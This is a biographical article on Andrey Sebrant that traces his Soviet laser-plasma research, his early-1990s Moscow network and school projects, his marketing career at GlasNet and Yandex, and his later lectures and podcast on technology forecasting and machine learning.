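# Andrey Sebrant: from laser physics to the Russian internet and marketing at Yandex

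## Laser physicist and teacher of computer networks, 1980 to 1992

Andrey Sebrant (Андрей Себрант, also spelled Andrei) is a Russian laser physicist who moved into internet companies in the 1990s and later directed product marketing at Yandex, the Russian search company. Webit's *Andrey Sebrant*, a short speaker biography from a technology conference, lists laser research in the late 1980s, marketing at the early internet provider GlasNet, and work at Yandex from 2004. He later recorded podcasts and lectured, and the interviewer in ITMO News' *On podcasts and “progressorship”* counted him among the "patriarchs" of Russian information technology. Before he had any job in the network business, Sebrant was teaching Moscow schoolchildren to use computer networks, and arguing about who could afford them, while still running a laser group at a nuclear institute.

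### Lasers, metals and plasma

Math-Net.Ru, a Russian database of scientific journals, lists fourteen physics papers on its author page for him, *Sebrant, Andrei Yulianovich*. The first dates from 1980 and the last three from 1995. Eleven of them appeared in *Kvantovaya Elektronika*, a laser physics journal that also had an English edition. Most deal with what happens when a powerful laser pulse strikes a solid, usually a metal, and a plasma forms in front of it. A plasma is a gas so hot that electrons have broken free of their atoms. The list has nothing between 1980 and 1986, and it omits at least one article, which Sebrant and thirteen co-authors published in the American journal *Applied Optics*.

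In that article, *TIR-1 carbon dioxide laser system for fusion*, Adamovich, Anisimov and colleagues (1980) explained the purpose of the early work. The Kurchatov Institute, the Soviet nuclear research centre in Moscow, and the Efremov Institute were building pulsed carbon dioxide lasers for research on nuclear fusion. Researchers hoped to heat a plasma with the lasers' infrared light until atomic nuclei fused. A companion paper by ten of the physicists, including Sebrant, *Formation of nanosecond 100 GW radiation pulses in the TIR-1 CO2 laser* (Anisimov, Baranov and colleagues, 1980), described how a single-beam machine formed its pulses. A master oscillator produced the initial light, an electro-optic switch shaped it into a short pulse, and a chain of amplifiers raised its energy. Gas filters between the amplifiers absorbed stray weak light that would otherwise have drained the amplifiers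 too early. The pulse ended in a chamber with a target.

A hundred gigawatts sounds like the output of a hundred large power stations, and for an instant it is. The energy in the pulse is the power multiplied by the time it lasts. For one nanosecond, a billionth of a second:

100,000,000,000 watts × 0.000000001 seconds = 100 joules

That energy is about enough to lift a ten-kilogram weight by one metre. The calculation assumes constant power, whereas the power of a real pulse rises and falls, and a two-nanosecond pulse at the same power would carry 200 joules. The energy is modest either way, but the machine was remarkable for delivering it in about a nanosecond, the time light takes to travel thirty centimetres.

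By the later 1980s the group was mostly using longer and gentler pulses, lasting microseconds, and the titles of its papers shifted from fusion towards the treatment of metals. When a pulse hits metal, the surface reflects most of the infrared light. The small part it absorbs heats a thin layer faster than the heat can spread into the metal below, so the layer melts and boils, and a jet of vapour leaves the surface. The vapour contains a few free electrons, which absorb energy from the light as they collide with atoms and ions. The most energetic of them knock more electrons loose, and these absorb light too. The vapour soon becomes a plasma that stops the beam from reaching the metal, an effect physicists call screening.

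The energy has to go somewhere, and most of it goes into the side of the plasma that faces the laser. That edge heats the cold gas next to it until the gas also ionises, turns opaque and begins to absorb. The absorbing layer therefore travels up the beam, away from the target and towards the laser. This moving layer is a laser absorption wave. In one kind, the subsonic radiation wave, radiation from the plasma heats the gas ahead. In the other, optical detonation, the plasma expands so violently that it drives a shock wave, and the shock does the heating. An ordinary detonation works the same way, except that there the explosive supplies the energy and here the laser does. The standard theory of optical detonation gives the speed D of the wave as

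D³ = 2(γ² − 1) I / ρ

where I is the power of the beam per unit of area, ρ is the density of the cold gas, and γ is a number that describes how the gas responds to compression. Because the speed enters as a cube, a beam eight times as intense only doubles it. So does thinning the gas to an eighth of its density.

Sideways expansion complicates this picture, since a plasma that can spread in all directions cools and thins. In *Absorption waves maintained by CO laser radiation*, another team, Bakeev, Vasil'ev and colleagues (1983), fired a carbon monoxide laser at metals at 0.5 to 2.5 megawatts per square centimetre. Keeping the plasma jet from spreading changed the result from plain evaporation to an absorption wave in the air.

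A narrow metal tube confines a plasma in this way, and Sebrant's group published several papers on such tubes. In *Laser absorption waves in metal capillaries* (1987), Anisimov, Arutyunyan and eight colleagues, including Sebrant, sent carbon dioxide laser pulses into the tubes, measured how the speed of the plasma front varied with air pressure, and modelled the process numerically. The time an opaque layer took to form depended on how much energy the pulse had delivered by then. The pulse's shape and the gas pressure made little difference, which fits the idea that the light must first heat and evaporate some metal from the tube.

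A year later Anisimov, Kozolupenko and Sebrant (1988), in *Plasma transparency in laser absorption waves in metal capillaries*, examined how much laser light came out of the far end of a metal tube. With five-microsecond pulses and tubes longer than 20 millimetres, the plasma absorbed all the light at air pressures from a hundredth of an atmosphere to one atmosphere. In a 12-millimetre tube the plasma became partly transparent again. This matters for drilling metal with a laser, because a deep, narrow hole is a kind of capillary and the plasma in it can keep the beam from reaching the bottom.

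It is hard to tell how much of this work was Sebrant's own. V. N. Anisimov is listed first on thirteen of the fourteen papers, but the names are always in Russian alphabetical order, so the order doesn't show who contributed most. The papers also don't establish where Sebrant worked at what times, and Math-Net.Ru lists no employer or degree for him. The American visitor who described him in 1992 calls him a "PhD physicist", presumably meaning the Soviet degree of candidate of sciences, and names no university.

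That visitor also links the physicist to the later marketing director. The 1980 papers connect an A. Yu. Sebrant with carbon dioxide lasers and the Kurchatov Institute's fusion work. In 1992 the visitor's host was an Andrei Sebrant who ran a laser at a Kurchatov branch and had an email address at GlasNet. According to Webit, Andrey Sebrant was a laser physicist in the late 1980s, then ran marketing at GlasNet, then joined Yandex. These are probably the same man, since two people are unlikely to share an uncommon surname, a speciality and a connection to the same small network.

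### A laboratory without money

The visitor was Gordon Cook, a network consultant from New Jersey, who wrote *Russian Telecommunications* (1992) after eleven days with Sebrant in Moscow that April. He had come to find out who was building computer networks in Russia. Sebrant did preliminary research for him by email, arranged meetings, went with him to most of them and interpreted when an official preferred to speak Russian. Cook was therefore writing as a guest, and he openly admired Sebrant. The details of pay and staffing probably came from Sebrant, but they are broadly consistent with the other wages in the study, and there is no obvious reason to doubt them. Cook's remark that Sebrant had been doing "world class research" only three years earlier deserves more caution.

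By Cook's account, Sebrant had been at the Kurchatov branch for fifteen years, which puts his arrival around 1977, and led a team of twelve. He earned 1,200 rubles a month, then worth $12. Clerks at the foot of the escalators in the Moscow metro earned 2,500 rubles, and miners and metro train engineers earned 15,000. To make ends meet, Sebrant was translating *Rambo III* into Russian. He was also barely able to buy helium for the laser, because sellers could get more for it as filling for Mickey Mouse balloons in street markets. Carbon dioxide lasers normally run on a gas mixture that includes helium, so if his laser was of the type in the papers, the difficulty of buying it threatened his experiments.

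Things were worse by the autumn, when Cook came back and stayed with Sebrant again. Cook's second study, *Russian Telecommunications After the Revolution* (1992), describes a gifted spectroscopist who had left Sebrant's laboratory to join a group that flew to Singapore for computer parts and assembled two machines a day in Moscow. He now made 35,000 rubles a month and brought chocolate to his former colleagues, who made 1,500, about $5 at the time. In November Sebrant wrote to Cook that he could hardly find a seminar in his field still open in Moscow and had to email former Muscovites in Israel and the United States to talk about science. He thought he could still manage as a physicist because he had once spent ten to fourteen hours a day in the laboratory, but he worried about students who would have to learn the trade while holding down three jobs.

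Sebrant continued his research for at least a while. After a gap from 1990, Math-Net.Ru lists one more paper by him in 1993 and three in 1995, all on laser plasmas, though the experiments may have been done long before publication.

### Who could afford a network

Physicists in Sebrant's position used network connections for their work, and he had already lost access once. His institute had an account on Pandora, a computer in San Francisco that served Russian users. Sebrant told Cook that the institute removed him and a colleague named Dolgov from its list of users when they declined to advertise all the administration's ideas over the network and began to criticise some of them.

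In his research for Cook, Sebrant found the same weakness on a national scale. Ross Telecom, the former Soviet communications ministry, controlled every telephone line and satellite channel in the country and charged the networks what it liked. On 13 February 1992 Sebrant wrote that he had always assumed there would be options. He now saw that the government could cut Russians off from the world as easily as in Stalin's time, with a "Dollar curtain" of fees. On 1 April Ross Telecom imposed surcharges on international modem traffic: 20 per cent for educational bodies, 300 per cent for government bodies and 1,000 per cent for businesses.

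As Sebrant visited the networks with Cook, he kept returning to ownership and customers. Relcom, by far the largest, had its main computers inside the Kurchatov Institute, and he said it existed only through the good will of the institute's director, Evgenii Velikhov. A company called Belcom described a satellite network for Western oil firms in Siberia, with spare capacity for local people. Cook was hopeful, but Sebrant expected the spare capacity to go to the local authorities, who in the countryside were probably the old Party bosses. He added that oil workers were among the best-paid people in Russia and could probably pay for a connection anyway. At IASnet, the oldest Russian network, he thought it a bad sign that the director had never heard of a state-backed competitor. One of the engineers told him privately that the network was down to 500 customers and losing about a hundred a month.

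All this may foreshadow Sebrant's later career as a marketing director, but he was not yet especially good at judging prices. He guessed that an American modem Cook had brought for a network operator in St Petersburg would sell for 100,000 rubles. The operator, who had a buyer, told him it would sell for 350,000.

Sebrant explained his position in letters he sent after Cook had gone home. He liked the people who ran Relcom and thought their work necessary, but he complained that they were connecting organisations and nobody was connecting individuals. A thin layer of rich people, bureaucrats and computer experts had access, and everybody else went without. He called this layer the "networklatura", after the *nomenklatura*, the Soviet Union's privileged officials. Even at GlasNet, he wrote, the monthly fee came to an average month's salary. The prices Cook collected support this. GlasNet charged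 1,800 rubles a month before any use, one and a half times Sebrant's pay, and Relcom charged 2,400, twice his pay. He wanted an account to cost about as much as a subscription to a professional journal.

Sebrant acknowledged that this was economically idealistic. The networks had to pay Ross Telecom, and businesses were the customers with money. He argued that some organisations should still support work that brought no immediate profit.

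### Datasphere

His own attempt at such work was Datasphere, a non-profit centre for teaching Moscow school pupils to use computer networks. The name came from science fiction, where it meant a worldwide network open to everyone. In 1991 he had begun working weekly with three Moscow schools, numbers 1284, 23 and 444. After lessons, the pupils went online and discussed what they found, on subjects from English literature to biology and computer science. Sebrant reported that teachers and pupils were willing to give it several hours a week. In 1992 two of the schools joined *My World Is Your World*, a UNESCO project hosted by an American educational network. But he had too little equipment, too few helpers and no room of his own, so he could do little for most of the 1991–92 school year.

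On 18 March 1992 the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology solved part of the problem by approving the centre and letting it operate inside its Department of the Problems of Physics and Energy. Department staff, schoolteachers and education specialists would run it, using the department's rooms and computers in the evenings and at weekends. Pupils would pay nothing. Schools that already had suitable machines could get free technical and teaching help, and the centre would coordinate their joint projects. Cook brought a used AT&T computer from California as a gift, but it did not work when it arrived.

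Sebrant told Cook that the centre aimed to teach pupils to use networks and simple communications software, involve them in projects run by bodies such as UNESCO and Greenpeace, and teach them word processing and databases, with some spreadsheets and graphics. He expected their English to improve in the process.

Sebrant wanted pupils with no interest in science because he thought they were the most likely to have a distorted idea of what computers were for. He meant to show them that writing and communicating on a computer required no programming or mathematics. This followed from his view that nearly all Russian network users so far were computer specialists, that a second wave of business users was arriving, and that neither group would bring in ordinary Muscovites. He believed that the schoolchildren of the time would grow up to find networks as natural as telephones and newspapers.

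Datasphere was small and not the first of its kind. *Учебные телекоммуникационные проекты* (Uvarov, 2023), a look back at Moscow's experimental school network, dates the first such projects in the country to the late 1980s, in a small group of innovative schools. *The international telecommunication project in the schools of Moscow and New York* (Uvarov and Prussakova, 1992) described a larger partnership, backed by the New York State education department and an American family foundation. Sebrant asked Cook to make very clear that Datasphere was one of many similar projects, "In no way the biggest or most important", and offered to name ten others that also needed help.

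Datasphere was to begin full operation in September 1992, but it is uncertain whether it did. Cook was back in Sebrant's flat that October, yet his autumn study does not mention the centre. The study is mostly about fibre-optic cable, investors and ministries, so the omission proves little, but Cook had written several enthusiastic pages about Datasphere in the spring and would probably have mentioned it again if classes had started on schedule. He does report that Pilotnet, a separate network with more than a hundred users in schools, was about to move onto GlasNet. Sebrant had evidently kept up his contacts with pupils abroad, because Dima Volodin, whom Cook ranked among the five best telecommunications experts in Russia, was scolding him for using the network to talk to Western schoolchildren when he could have been earning dollars with it.

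## Internet companies and Yandex, from the 1990s on

### GlasNet

Sebrant later took charge of marketing at GlasNet, the Moscow network where he had his email address in 1992. The Institute for Global Communications in San Francisco, which ran networks for American peace and environmental activists, had set up GlasNet as a non-profit project with the International Foundation, which had offices in Washington and Moscow. The network was fully working by June 1991 under Anatoly Voronov, a former newspaper editor. Voronov explained in *USSR GLASNET*, a notice from late that year, that the network was for the new citizens' groups challenging state-sponsored organisations, and that it charged only in rubles. His list of early users includes a Catholic information centre in Moscow, a physics society in Dnepropetrovsk and a movement against nuclear testing in Kazakhstan.

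Users connected to GlasNet with a computer and a modem, which turned data into sounds that a telephone line could carry. They dialled GlasNet's host computer in Moscow, an ordinary 386 machine running Unix, to read and write email and discussion-group messages. Mail for people abroad stayed on the host until it dialled a partner computer in San Francisco or London and the two machines exchanged their waiting mail. Voronov's 1992 notice, *GlasNet*, lists 22 incoming lines for more than 500 users. Two of the lines belonged to Iskra-2, a separate telephone network that the Soviet state had built for Communist officials. With about 23 users per line, GlasNet had reason to charge more during working hours. The price list Cook copied down that April gives rates of 50 kopecks a minute by day and 30 off-peak.

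Connecting was harder for users outside Moscow. Cook understood in April that people in St Petersburg, Murmansk and Vladivostok could already connect by calling a local number on a data network, but Voronov's later notice, *GlasNet: Expansion Problems*, dated the St Petersburg link only to December 1992. Everybody else outside the capital had to dial Moscow directly, sometimes through exchanges from the 1930s.

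GlasNet was growing from a very small base. Voronov reported 170 users on 1 November 1991, with 20 to 30 more joining each month. At that rate, it would have had about 300 by April 1992. Cook gives that figure in one passage, but in another he counts 200 users in Moscow and several dozen elsewhere. GlasNet had more than 600 users by December 1992, while Relcom had claimed 60,000 that April.

Sebrant knew Voronov by then. On 6 April 1992 Voronov came to Sebrant's flat to talk to Cook, having just moved GlasNet's machines into a transport ministry computer centre across the street. Voronov said that Evgenii Velikhov, who headed both the International Foundation and the Kurchatov Institute, had dismissed him in person because the Foundation's executive director had supported the attempted coup of August 1991 and Voronov had not. He said the Foundation then kept the offices, the donated equipment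 and 200,000 rubles that the Americans had sent for GlasNet. Cook doesn't give the Foundation's side.

GlasNet therefore needed income, and Voronov had many ideas for earning it. His 1991 notice proposed printing out emails and posting them to people without computers, delivering small sums in dollars, and meeting foreign users at Sheremetyevo airport with a taxi. In Sebrant's flat, he also proposed a nightly English translation of the Moscow television news, which two translators could produce for $500 a month. Cook doubted that anyone could sell this to Western companies. Voronov replied that if Cook found him ten trial customers, he would send them an English business newsletter. GlasNet had raised its rates six times in March alone to keep up with the telephone monopoly's charges. It gave a discount to subscribers who brought in new business, and the first 300 kilobytes of foreign email,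 worth about 1,500 rubles at the listed price, were free. GlasNet was already dealing with marketing problems, though it probably had no marketing department until at least a year later.

Webit gives no dates for Sebrant's job there, but it probably began after the autumn of 1992, when he was still running his laboratory. In *How the Soviet Union Sent Its First Man to the Internet*, a message to a mailing list of internet historians, Burkov (2016) recalled that GlasNet became a commercial provider in 1993 and that Sovam Teleport, another Moscow provider, bought it in 1998. Dmitry Burkov had been a director of Relcom and knew the business at first hand, but he was writing from memory eighteen years after the sale. The best guess is that Sebrant held the job in the mid-1990s, perhaps while finishing his last physics papers, which appeared in 1995.

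By about 1994 GlasNet offered all its users a dial-up connection to the full internet, which was easier to explain to customers than batches of mail. It charged around $15 to join and 75 rubles a minute, according to The Moscow Times' *Avenues Open Up For Internet Users*. Ten hours online in a month would have cost 45,000 rubles, which was worth anywhere from $13 to $36 because the ruble lost more than half its value during 1994. The same ten hours cost $60 at Relcom and $100 at Sovam Teleport, and Demos, another large provider, charged a flat $300 to $500 a month. The article described GlasNet as better for "dabblers" than for heavy users because its capacity was limited.

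Those dabblers were much closer to the people Sebrant had wanted on the networks in 1992, when he complained that nobody was connecting individuals. There is no evidence of what he decided at GlasNet, including whether he had a part in its low prices, or of how many customers he won. In 1996 Voronov, who still headed the company, told the *New York Times* that the internet was America's "ultimate act of intellectual colonialism", a remark that Russian Life (2005) called notorious. By 1998 GlasNet belonged to Sovam Teleport and was using its network.

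### Editor and portal manager

Few details are known about Sebrant's next jobs. Webit reports that he edited the Russian pages of About.com, an American website where each editor covered one subject. The site opened in 1997 as The Mining Company and became About.com in 1999, so he did this work no earlier than the late 1990s. Webit also says he was in charge of planning and production at a web portal that it calls the largest in Europe at the time. Portals gathered news, search, email and links on one front page, in the hope that people would start every visit to the web there.

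The biography doesn't name the portal, so its claim that the portal was the "largest" is impossible to check. The word could refer to visitors, pages or the number of countries served, and the ranking of portals changed quickly in those years. The order of his jobs is also uncertain, since the biography dates them only to "different times of his career".

Speaker biographies generally have this problem. The speaker or the employer usually writes them, and a conference prints them to attract an audience. Webit used the same text about Sebrant on two pages. Such biographies are fairly dependable on job titles, because colleagues in the audience would notice a false one, but much less dependable on achievements. For example, the claim that Sebrant was "instrumental" in several popular Russian web projects is made without naming any of them.

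From 2002 he was also editor-in-chief of the *Russian Journal of Internet Marketing*, and Webit still listed him in that post after 2008. So for several years he edited the journal while working as a marketing executive at Yandex, which depended on selling internet advertising. Readers comparing Yandex's advertising with a rival's would have wanted to know this, though it need not have distorted the journal, and in a young trade most people qualified to edit it would have worked for a company with a stake in the subject.

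### Two posts at Yandex

In 2004 Sebrant joined Yandex, which had run a Russian-language search engine since 1997. He spent four years as director of special projects in the marketing department. Webit does not describe these projects. In 2008 he became director of product marketing, responsible for strategic planning, product development, market research and analytics, and for advertising and other communication that reached tens of millions of users.

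Product development is the surprising item on that list, because in many companies the marketing department only sells the finished product. Product marketing starts earlier, by researching what people need and reporting the results to the engineers. Webit's wording suggests that Sebrant had a say at that stage, though "supervises" could mean anything from choosing features to attending meetings.

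Sebrant gave his fullest account of how he thought about Yandex in an interview with the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a foreign policy think tank in Moscow. The interview is undated, but several details place it in late 2015. A picture caption mentions a meeting on 22 October of information technology ministers from the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa), who first met in Moscow in October 2015. Sebrant also said that Yandex had started its email service about fifteen years earlier, and the service opened in 2000.

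### Minibuses and local knowledge

The interviewer, Maria Smekalova, began by calling Yandex a global company, and Sebrant objected to the word. He said a global company makes one product for many markets and then adds local touches. He preferred "translocal", a term used by Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh. The underlying technology was the same as a Western company's, but Yandex fitted the product to the country's language and habits from the start.

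Sebrant's example was the *marshrutka*, a fixed-route minibus that many people in Russian cities use. When Yandex built a public transport app, it had to include the minibus routes. He argued that a foreign company would have thought only of buses, because every country has them. An app without the minibuses would have worked as software but sent people to the wrong stop.

Yandex organised its foreign offices on the same principle. Programmers in Belarus and Ukraine worked on technology for every market, including search. In Turkey, Turkish staff decided what a product for Turkey should do, and engineers in Russia, Belarus or Ukraine might then build it. Offices in China and Switzerland only sold advertising to local companies that wanted Russian customers. In the Moscow office of 3,500 people, Sebrant could think of fewer than a dozen foreigners.

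Once Google knows that minibuses matter, it can buy or collect the routes too. Yandex's advantage lasts only if its local staff keep noticing such things sooner, and Sebrant offered no evidence that they do beyond the minibus example.

His answer was less convincing when Smekalova asked whether the conflict in Ukraine had affected the company's mixed teams. He said that fortunately it had not, because the company's culture did not let people mix business with political views, which he considered a personal matter. That culture could not protect the company from government action. In May 2017 the Ukrainian government imposed sanctions on Yandex and ordered internet providers to block its services, and the company closed its Ukrainian offices soon afterwards.

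### Clicks as votes

Sebrant told RIAC that rating everything in the world was one of Yandex's main activities. He meant search results above all, but also goods in its online marketplace and the cars that its taxi app sent to customers. He explained that a list of search results is a rating, in which a site's position on the page serves the same purpose as a hotel's stars.

He then described how users help set the order of search results. When somebody types a query, Yandex lists the sites its algorithm expects to interest that person. If he opens one and never comes back to the query, he has probably found what he wanted, and Yandex treats this as a vote for the site. If he comes straight back and tries the next link, the first site probably didn't have it. Yandex collects data on this behaviour from large numbers of people and combines it with hundreds of other signals, some of which resemble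 the citation counts scientists use to judge a journal.

An invented example shows why the second step matters. Suppose 60 people open the first site in the list and 40 of them return to the list within seconds, while 15 people open the third site and only two return. The first site gets four times as many clicks but satisfies only a third of its visitors, against 87 per cent for the third. Ranking by clicks alone would leave the order unchanged, but taking the quick returns into account could move the third site up.

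Sebrant trusted users' behaviour more than their stated opinions. He said that people press a "like" button or award stars on impulse, whereas someone who reads a page for a long time, or closes it in shock, reveals a reaction without meaning to. Yandex did use explicit ratings for music, cafés and restaurants. Sebrant put more trust in the ratings on KinoPoisk, a film site whose users thought hard about whether a film deserved three stars or four.

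Sebrant did not discuss some problems with this. People tend to open the first result because it is first, so a high position produces the clicks that then seem to justify it. A person who never returns to a query may have given up. Once website owners know that clicks count, some will pay for false ones. Sebrant did acknowledge that a page one user rejects may be what another wants. Search engineers can correct for much of this, for instance by comparing a site's clicks with what any site would get in the same position. But the result is then an estimate of what users wanted, and no longer much like the "popular vote" he compared it to.

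He was scathing about the academics who might have studied this behaviour. He said Yandex had been ready to work with outside institutes, but nothing came of it because sociologists and economists had no idea how much data it held and were too "imperceptive". He named no institute, and there may have been better reasons for caution, since he had stressed a few sentences earlier that people entrusted this information to Yandex and did not want it disclosed.

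### Whom Yandex taught, and why

Teaching was a personal cause for Sebrant in 1992, when he tried to get Moscow schoolchildren onto computer networks for free. At Yandex, he openly described teaching as a business need and gave a different reason for teaching each kind of student.

Yandex's School of Data Analysis gave advanced training to future specialists, some of whom the company hoped to hire. It trained many more than Yandex needed to recruit because Sebrant believed that talented people would leave Russia if they had nobody to talk to. He said that a scientist cannot survive alone and needs to see colleagues of his own level every day, in the corridor or over lunch, not just at a yearly conference. Sebrant had experienced this isolation himself in the year when he could hardly find a physics seminar still open in Moscow. He also blamed it for the collapse of half of Russia's production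 capacity, but that greatly overstates its effect. Russian factories in the 1990s also lost their state orders, their suppliers and their customers' money.

Advertisers needed lessons for another reason. A television channel gets most of its income from a few dozen big companies and can look after each one. Yandex had hundreds of thousands of advertisers, most of them small or medium-sized, who bought and managed their own advertisements. One who did not understand the tools would buy the wrong thing, be disappointed and never come back. Universities were no help, in his view, because their marketing courses were hopelessly out of date and there were no textbooks on the subject yet. (He had by then spent more than a decade as editor of a journal in the field.)

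Yandex also taught programmers and website owners to build on its services. For example, a shop might want a map with directions on its website but be unable to afford to write a mapping program. Yandex let outsiders add its maps to their own pages through an API, a set of commands by which one program can use another. This gave the shop a map and put Yandex's service on another website, but the shop's webmaster had to be taught what the map could do and what to request from Yandex.

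### Turkey and the rest of Europe

When Smekalova asked whether Russia could export more technology, Sebrant replied, "As insolent as it may sound, there is nothing we can learn in Europe." He said Yandex was the largest internet company in Europe and the second largest, Mail.Ru, was based in Moscow. American companies had bought or driven out nearly all the others. The only other large European service he could think of was the Norwegian browser Opera, which Yandex's browser had already overtaken.

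The claim that Yandex was the largest is plausible by number of visitors, since no other European country had a home-grown search engine with a comparable audience. It is wrong by sales, because Zalando, a Berlin online clothing retailer, took in about three billion euros in 2015, roughly three times as much as Yandex. Sebrant could hardly have excluded shops, since he listed "powerful e-commerce" among Russia's own strengths. He also overlooked Spotify, the Swedish music service, which was competing with Apple and Google worldwide.

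The conclusion would not follow in any case, since a large company can learn from a small one. When Yandex launched its browser in 2012, for example, it used technology from Opera, the company he had mentioned, to compress web pages on slow connections. He made a better point about independence. Russia had its own search engine, social network and online shops, and he said that nobody there would die if something happened to Amazon or eBay. Few countries in Europe were as independent of foreign internet services.

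Sebrant cited Turkey as proof that Yandex could compete abroad. Yandex had opened a search service there in 2011, where people had known only Google, and had won about 7 per cent of the desktop market. That was a respectable share against a competitor most people used out of habit, but it didn't include phones, which people were moving to. Most Turkish phones ran Google's Android system with Google's search already installed. Yandex complained about this to the Turkish competition authority, which fined Google in 2018. Yandex stayed in the country and was still the second search engine there in the 2020s, far behind Google.

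Throughout the interview Sebrant spoke as an executive and chose cases that suited Yandex. He was less guarded only once, at the very end. He said that Russians were all right when it came to brains, but that he would rather not comment on the ease of doing business in Russia.

### Strategic marketing and the sale of 2024

Yandex (2017) still called Sebrant director of product marketing in an August news item about its June conferences for advertisers in London and Berlin. He later became director of strategic marketing. The date of the change is uncertain, but it came after the summer of 2017 if Yandex's page was up to date. Strategic marketing involves looking further ahead, at where markets and technology are going and how the company should respond. He may have been doing much of this already, since his duties as director of product marketing included strategic planning.

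Yandex changed owners in 2024. On 5 February, after a year and a half of negotiations, its Dutch parent announced that it would sell most of the business to a group of Russian investors, according to the podcast episode *Yandex's restructuring and the future of Kremlin tech control* (2024). The deal separated Volozh and the foreign shareholders from the Russian operations, which included the search engine and the advertising that Sebrant had promoted during his years there. It is unclear whether he stayed on under the new owners. The last firm date for him in a named post at Yandex is August 2017.

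## Lecturer and broadcaster on technology

Sebrant was still at Yandex in October 2024, three months after the sale closed. The University of Belgrade (2024) announced that he would lecture at its Faculty of Electrical Engineering on 25 October and described him as Yandex's director of strategic marketing and a professor at the Higher School of Economics, a large university in Moscow. Attendees registered through a form on Yandex's website, so the company probably knew how the notice described him. The notice also gives his degree, candidate of physical and mathematical sciences, which Cook had left vague.

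Sebrant also appears in three undated articles from ITMO University, a technical university in St Petersburg. In one, ITMO News interviewed him after a lecture on machine learning, and he referred to Yandex as "we" and recalled what the company had told reporters at a product launch. In another, about podcasts, the ITMO News interviewer addressed him as a lecturer at the Higher School of Economics who remembered the world before Yandex.

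### From trade conferences to a podcast

Sebrant's next known audiences after the Moscow schoolchildren of 1991 were probably people in his own trade. Webit listed him as a speaker some time after he became Yandex's director of product marketing in 2008.

By 2017 he was lecturing at ITMO on how machines would affect people's work. The ITMO News report of that lecture mentions an August 2017 cover of *The Economist* and a film due in Moscow that autumn. The machine learning lecture can be dated to a few months later, in early 2018, because he described a Microsoft book published that January as about a month old.

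Sebrant's podcast, *Проветримся!* (roughly "Let's get some air"), was for general listeners. He told ITMO News that he started it out of boredom. Other podcasters kept inviting him and asking when robots would enslave humanity, or how Yandex's driverless cars would solve the trolley problem, the question of whom to hit when a vehicle can't avoid hitting someone. He enjoyed this at first, but then it annoyed him, and he decided that he should talk about what he wanted on his own podcast. He also writes a Telegram channel, TechSparks.

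Sebrant carried a recorder and a couple of microphones in his backpack and thought an expensive studio was overkill. He read a little about guests he didn't know well but otherwise improvised. One guest was Dimitri Ozerkov, who ran the Hermitage's contemporary art department and a master's programme in art and science at ITMO. Sebrant liked such people because he thought conventional engineering education taught students to copy the textbook for the rest of their lives.

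Telegram displays a channel's subscriber count and each post's view count. These figures measure reach, but not whether readers agree with the posts.

### Progressors

Another guest, Aleksandr Kapitonov, called himself a "progressor", a word from the novels of the Soviet science fiction writers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky. Sebrant explained that a progressor is someone from a highly developed civilisation who tries to bring less developed ones up to its level. In the novels, progressors come from a prosperous future Earth and work in disguise on other planets to speed up their history.

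The brothers had doubts about the job. In *Hard to Be a God* (1964), written before they had a word for it, a historian from Earth lives as a nobleman in a feudal kingdom and is supposed only to observe. The regime hunts down its scholars, and he finally draws his sword and kills many people. In a later novel, *The Time Wanderers*, investigators on Earth suspect that a more advanced race is doing the same kind of work on humanity, and the idea alarms them.

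The interviewer suggested that podcasting was a kind of progressorship too. Sebrant answered, "Damned if I know." He found the role interesting but did not claim it. The comparison is partly apt, because he thought people in technology companies could see further ahead than their audiences. It is inexact because progressors work in secret, while Sebrant's listeners knew who he was and could stop listening.

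### Who can see the future

According to ITMO News's summary of the 2017 lecture, Sebrant argued that employees of technology companies make better forecasts because they know which projects are under way at their own firms and at competitors. Scholars in the humanities were more sceptical, he said, partly because they could not imagine a machine doing intellectual work. He cited the board game Go. Writers at *Wired* and *The Wall Street Journal* said in 2014 that a machine would need at least ten more years to win, but DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

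The example is weaker than it looks. *Wired* got its ten-year estimate from Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs of the time and said he disliked making predictions. So a technical insider made the bad forecast, not the journalist who reported it. People at DeepMind might have done better, but that supports only the narrower claim that engineers know about their own projects. Engineers can still misjudge how long their work will take, as several carmakers did in those years when they promised driverless cars by about 2020.

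In his boldest forecast, Sebrant expected new laws to end sales of cars with internal combustion engines in Europe between 2025 and 2050. Teenagers still dreamed of designing engines and postgraduates still studied new fuels, and he compared such specialists to people fiddling with a dead body. In 2023 the European Union adopted a rule to end sales of new petrol and diesel cars from 2035, but in December 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening it. Moskal (2026), in *Кроссовер UMO 8, «люмены» и улучшенная Алиса AI*, reported that Yandex itself presented a hybrid car, which has a combustion engine alongside an electric motor, at its Young Con event that June.

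### Missing data and cautious managers

Sebrant was more careful in the 2018 interview, where he gave his fullest argument about why machine learning was spreading slowly outside the internet. In ordinary programming a person writes the rules, whereas a machine learning program gets many examples and adjusts its own settings until its answers fit them. In 2017 he had compared this to a child who picks up a language from playmates, cartoons and graffiti without hearing about tenses, and who cannot explain the grammar afterwards.

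A program that learns this way can't do much where nobody has collected examples. Sebrant told ITMO News that the data had to include failures as well as successes, and gave cardiograms as an example. Most were still paper printouts. Even a scanned one would not be enough, he said, because the data also had to show what treatment the patient received and whether he returned to an active life. Collecting this information could take years.

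An invented example shows why records of failures matter. Suppose doctors give one drug to 500 patients, of whom 450 recover, and another to 500 similar patients, of whom 350 recover. The first drug works for 90 per cent of patients and the second for 70 per cent. If the hospital keeps files only on those who recovered, the program has records of 450 successes for the first drug, 350 for the second and no failures for either. Both drugs then appear to work every time, and the only apparent difference is that the first was used more often.

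Sebrant's requirement is right for choosing a treatment but too strict for much else in medicine. A program can learn to read cardiograms as a cardiologist would from recordings and cardiologists' readings of them, without follow-up of the patients. Researchers at Stanford had already trained such a program in 2017 to recognise irregular heart rhythms. Their recordings came from a wearable monitor and were digital from the start, which supports his complaint about paper. The American regulator has since authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading scans, which hospitals already had as digital files.

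Sebrant described managers as the other obstacle. He asked students to imagine building a system and proving that it worked, only for their boss to limit it to a list of decisions he had personally approved. Sebrant thought this would waste the money spent on programmers and hardware.

Sebrant's complaint goes too far. If a steelworks has twenty approved recipes and the program picks the cheapest suitable one for each batch, it can save a good deal of money without inventing a new recipe. The list also limits the damage when the program is wrong. But the complaint is fair if the boss approves only what the foremen were already doing, or if the best recipe is one that nobody has tried.

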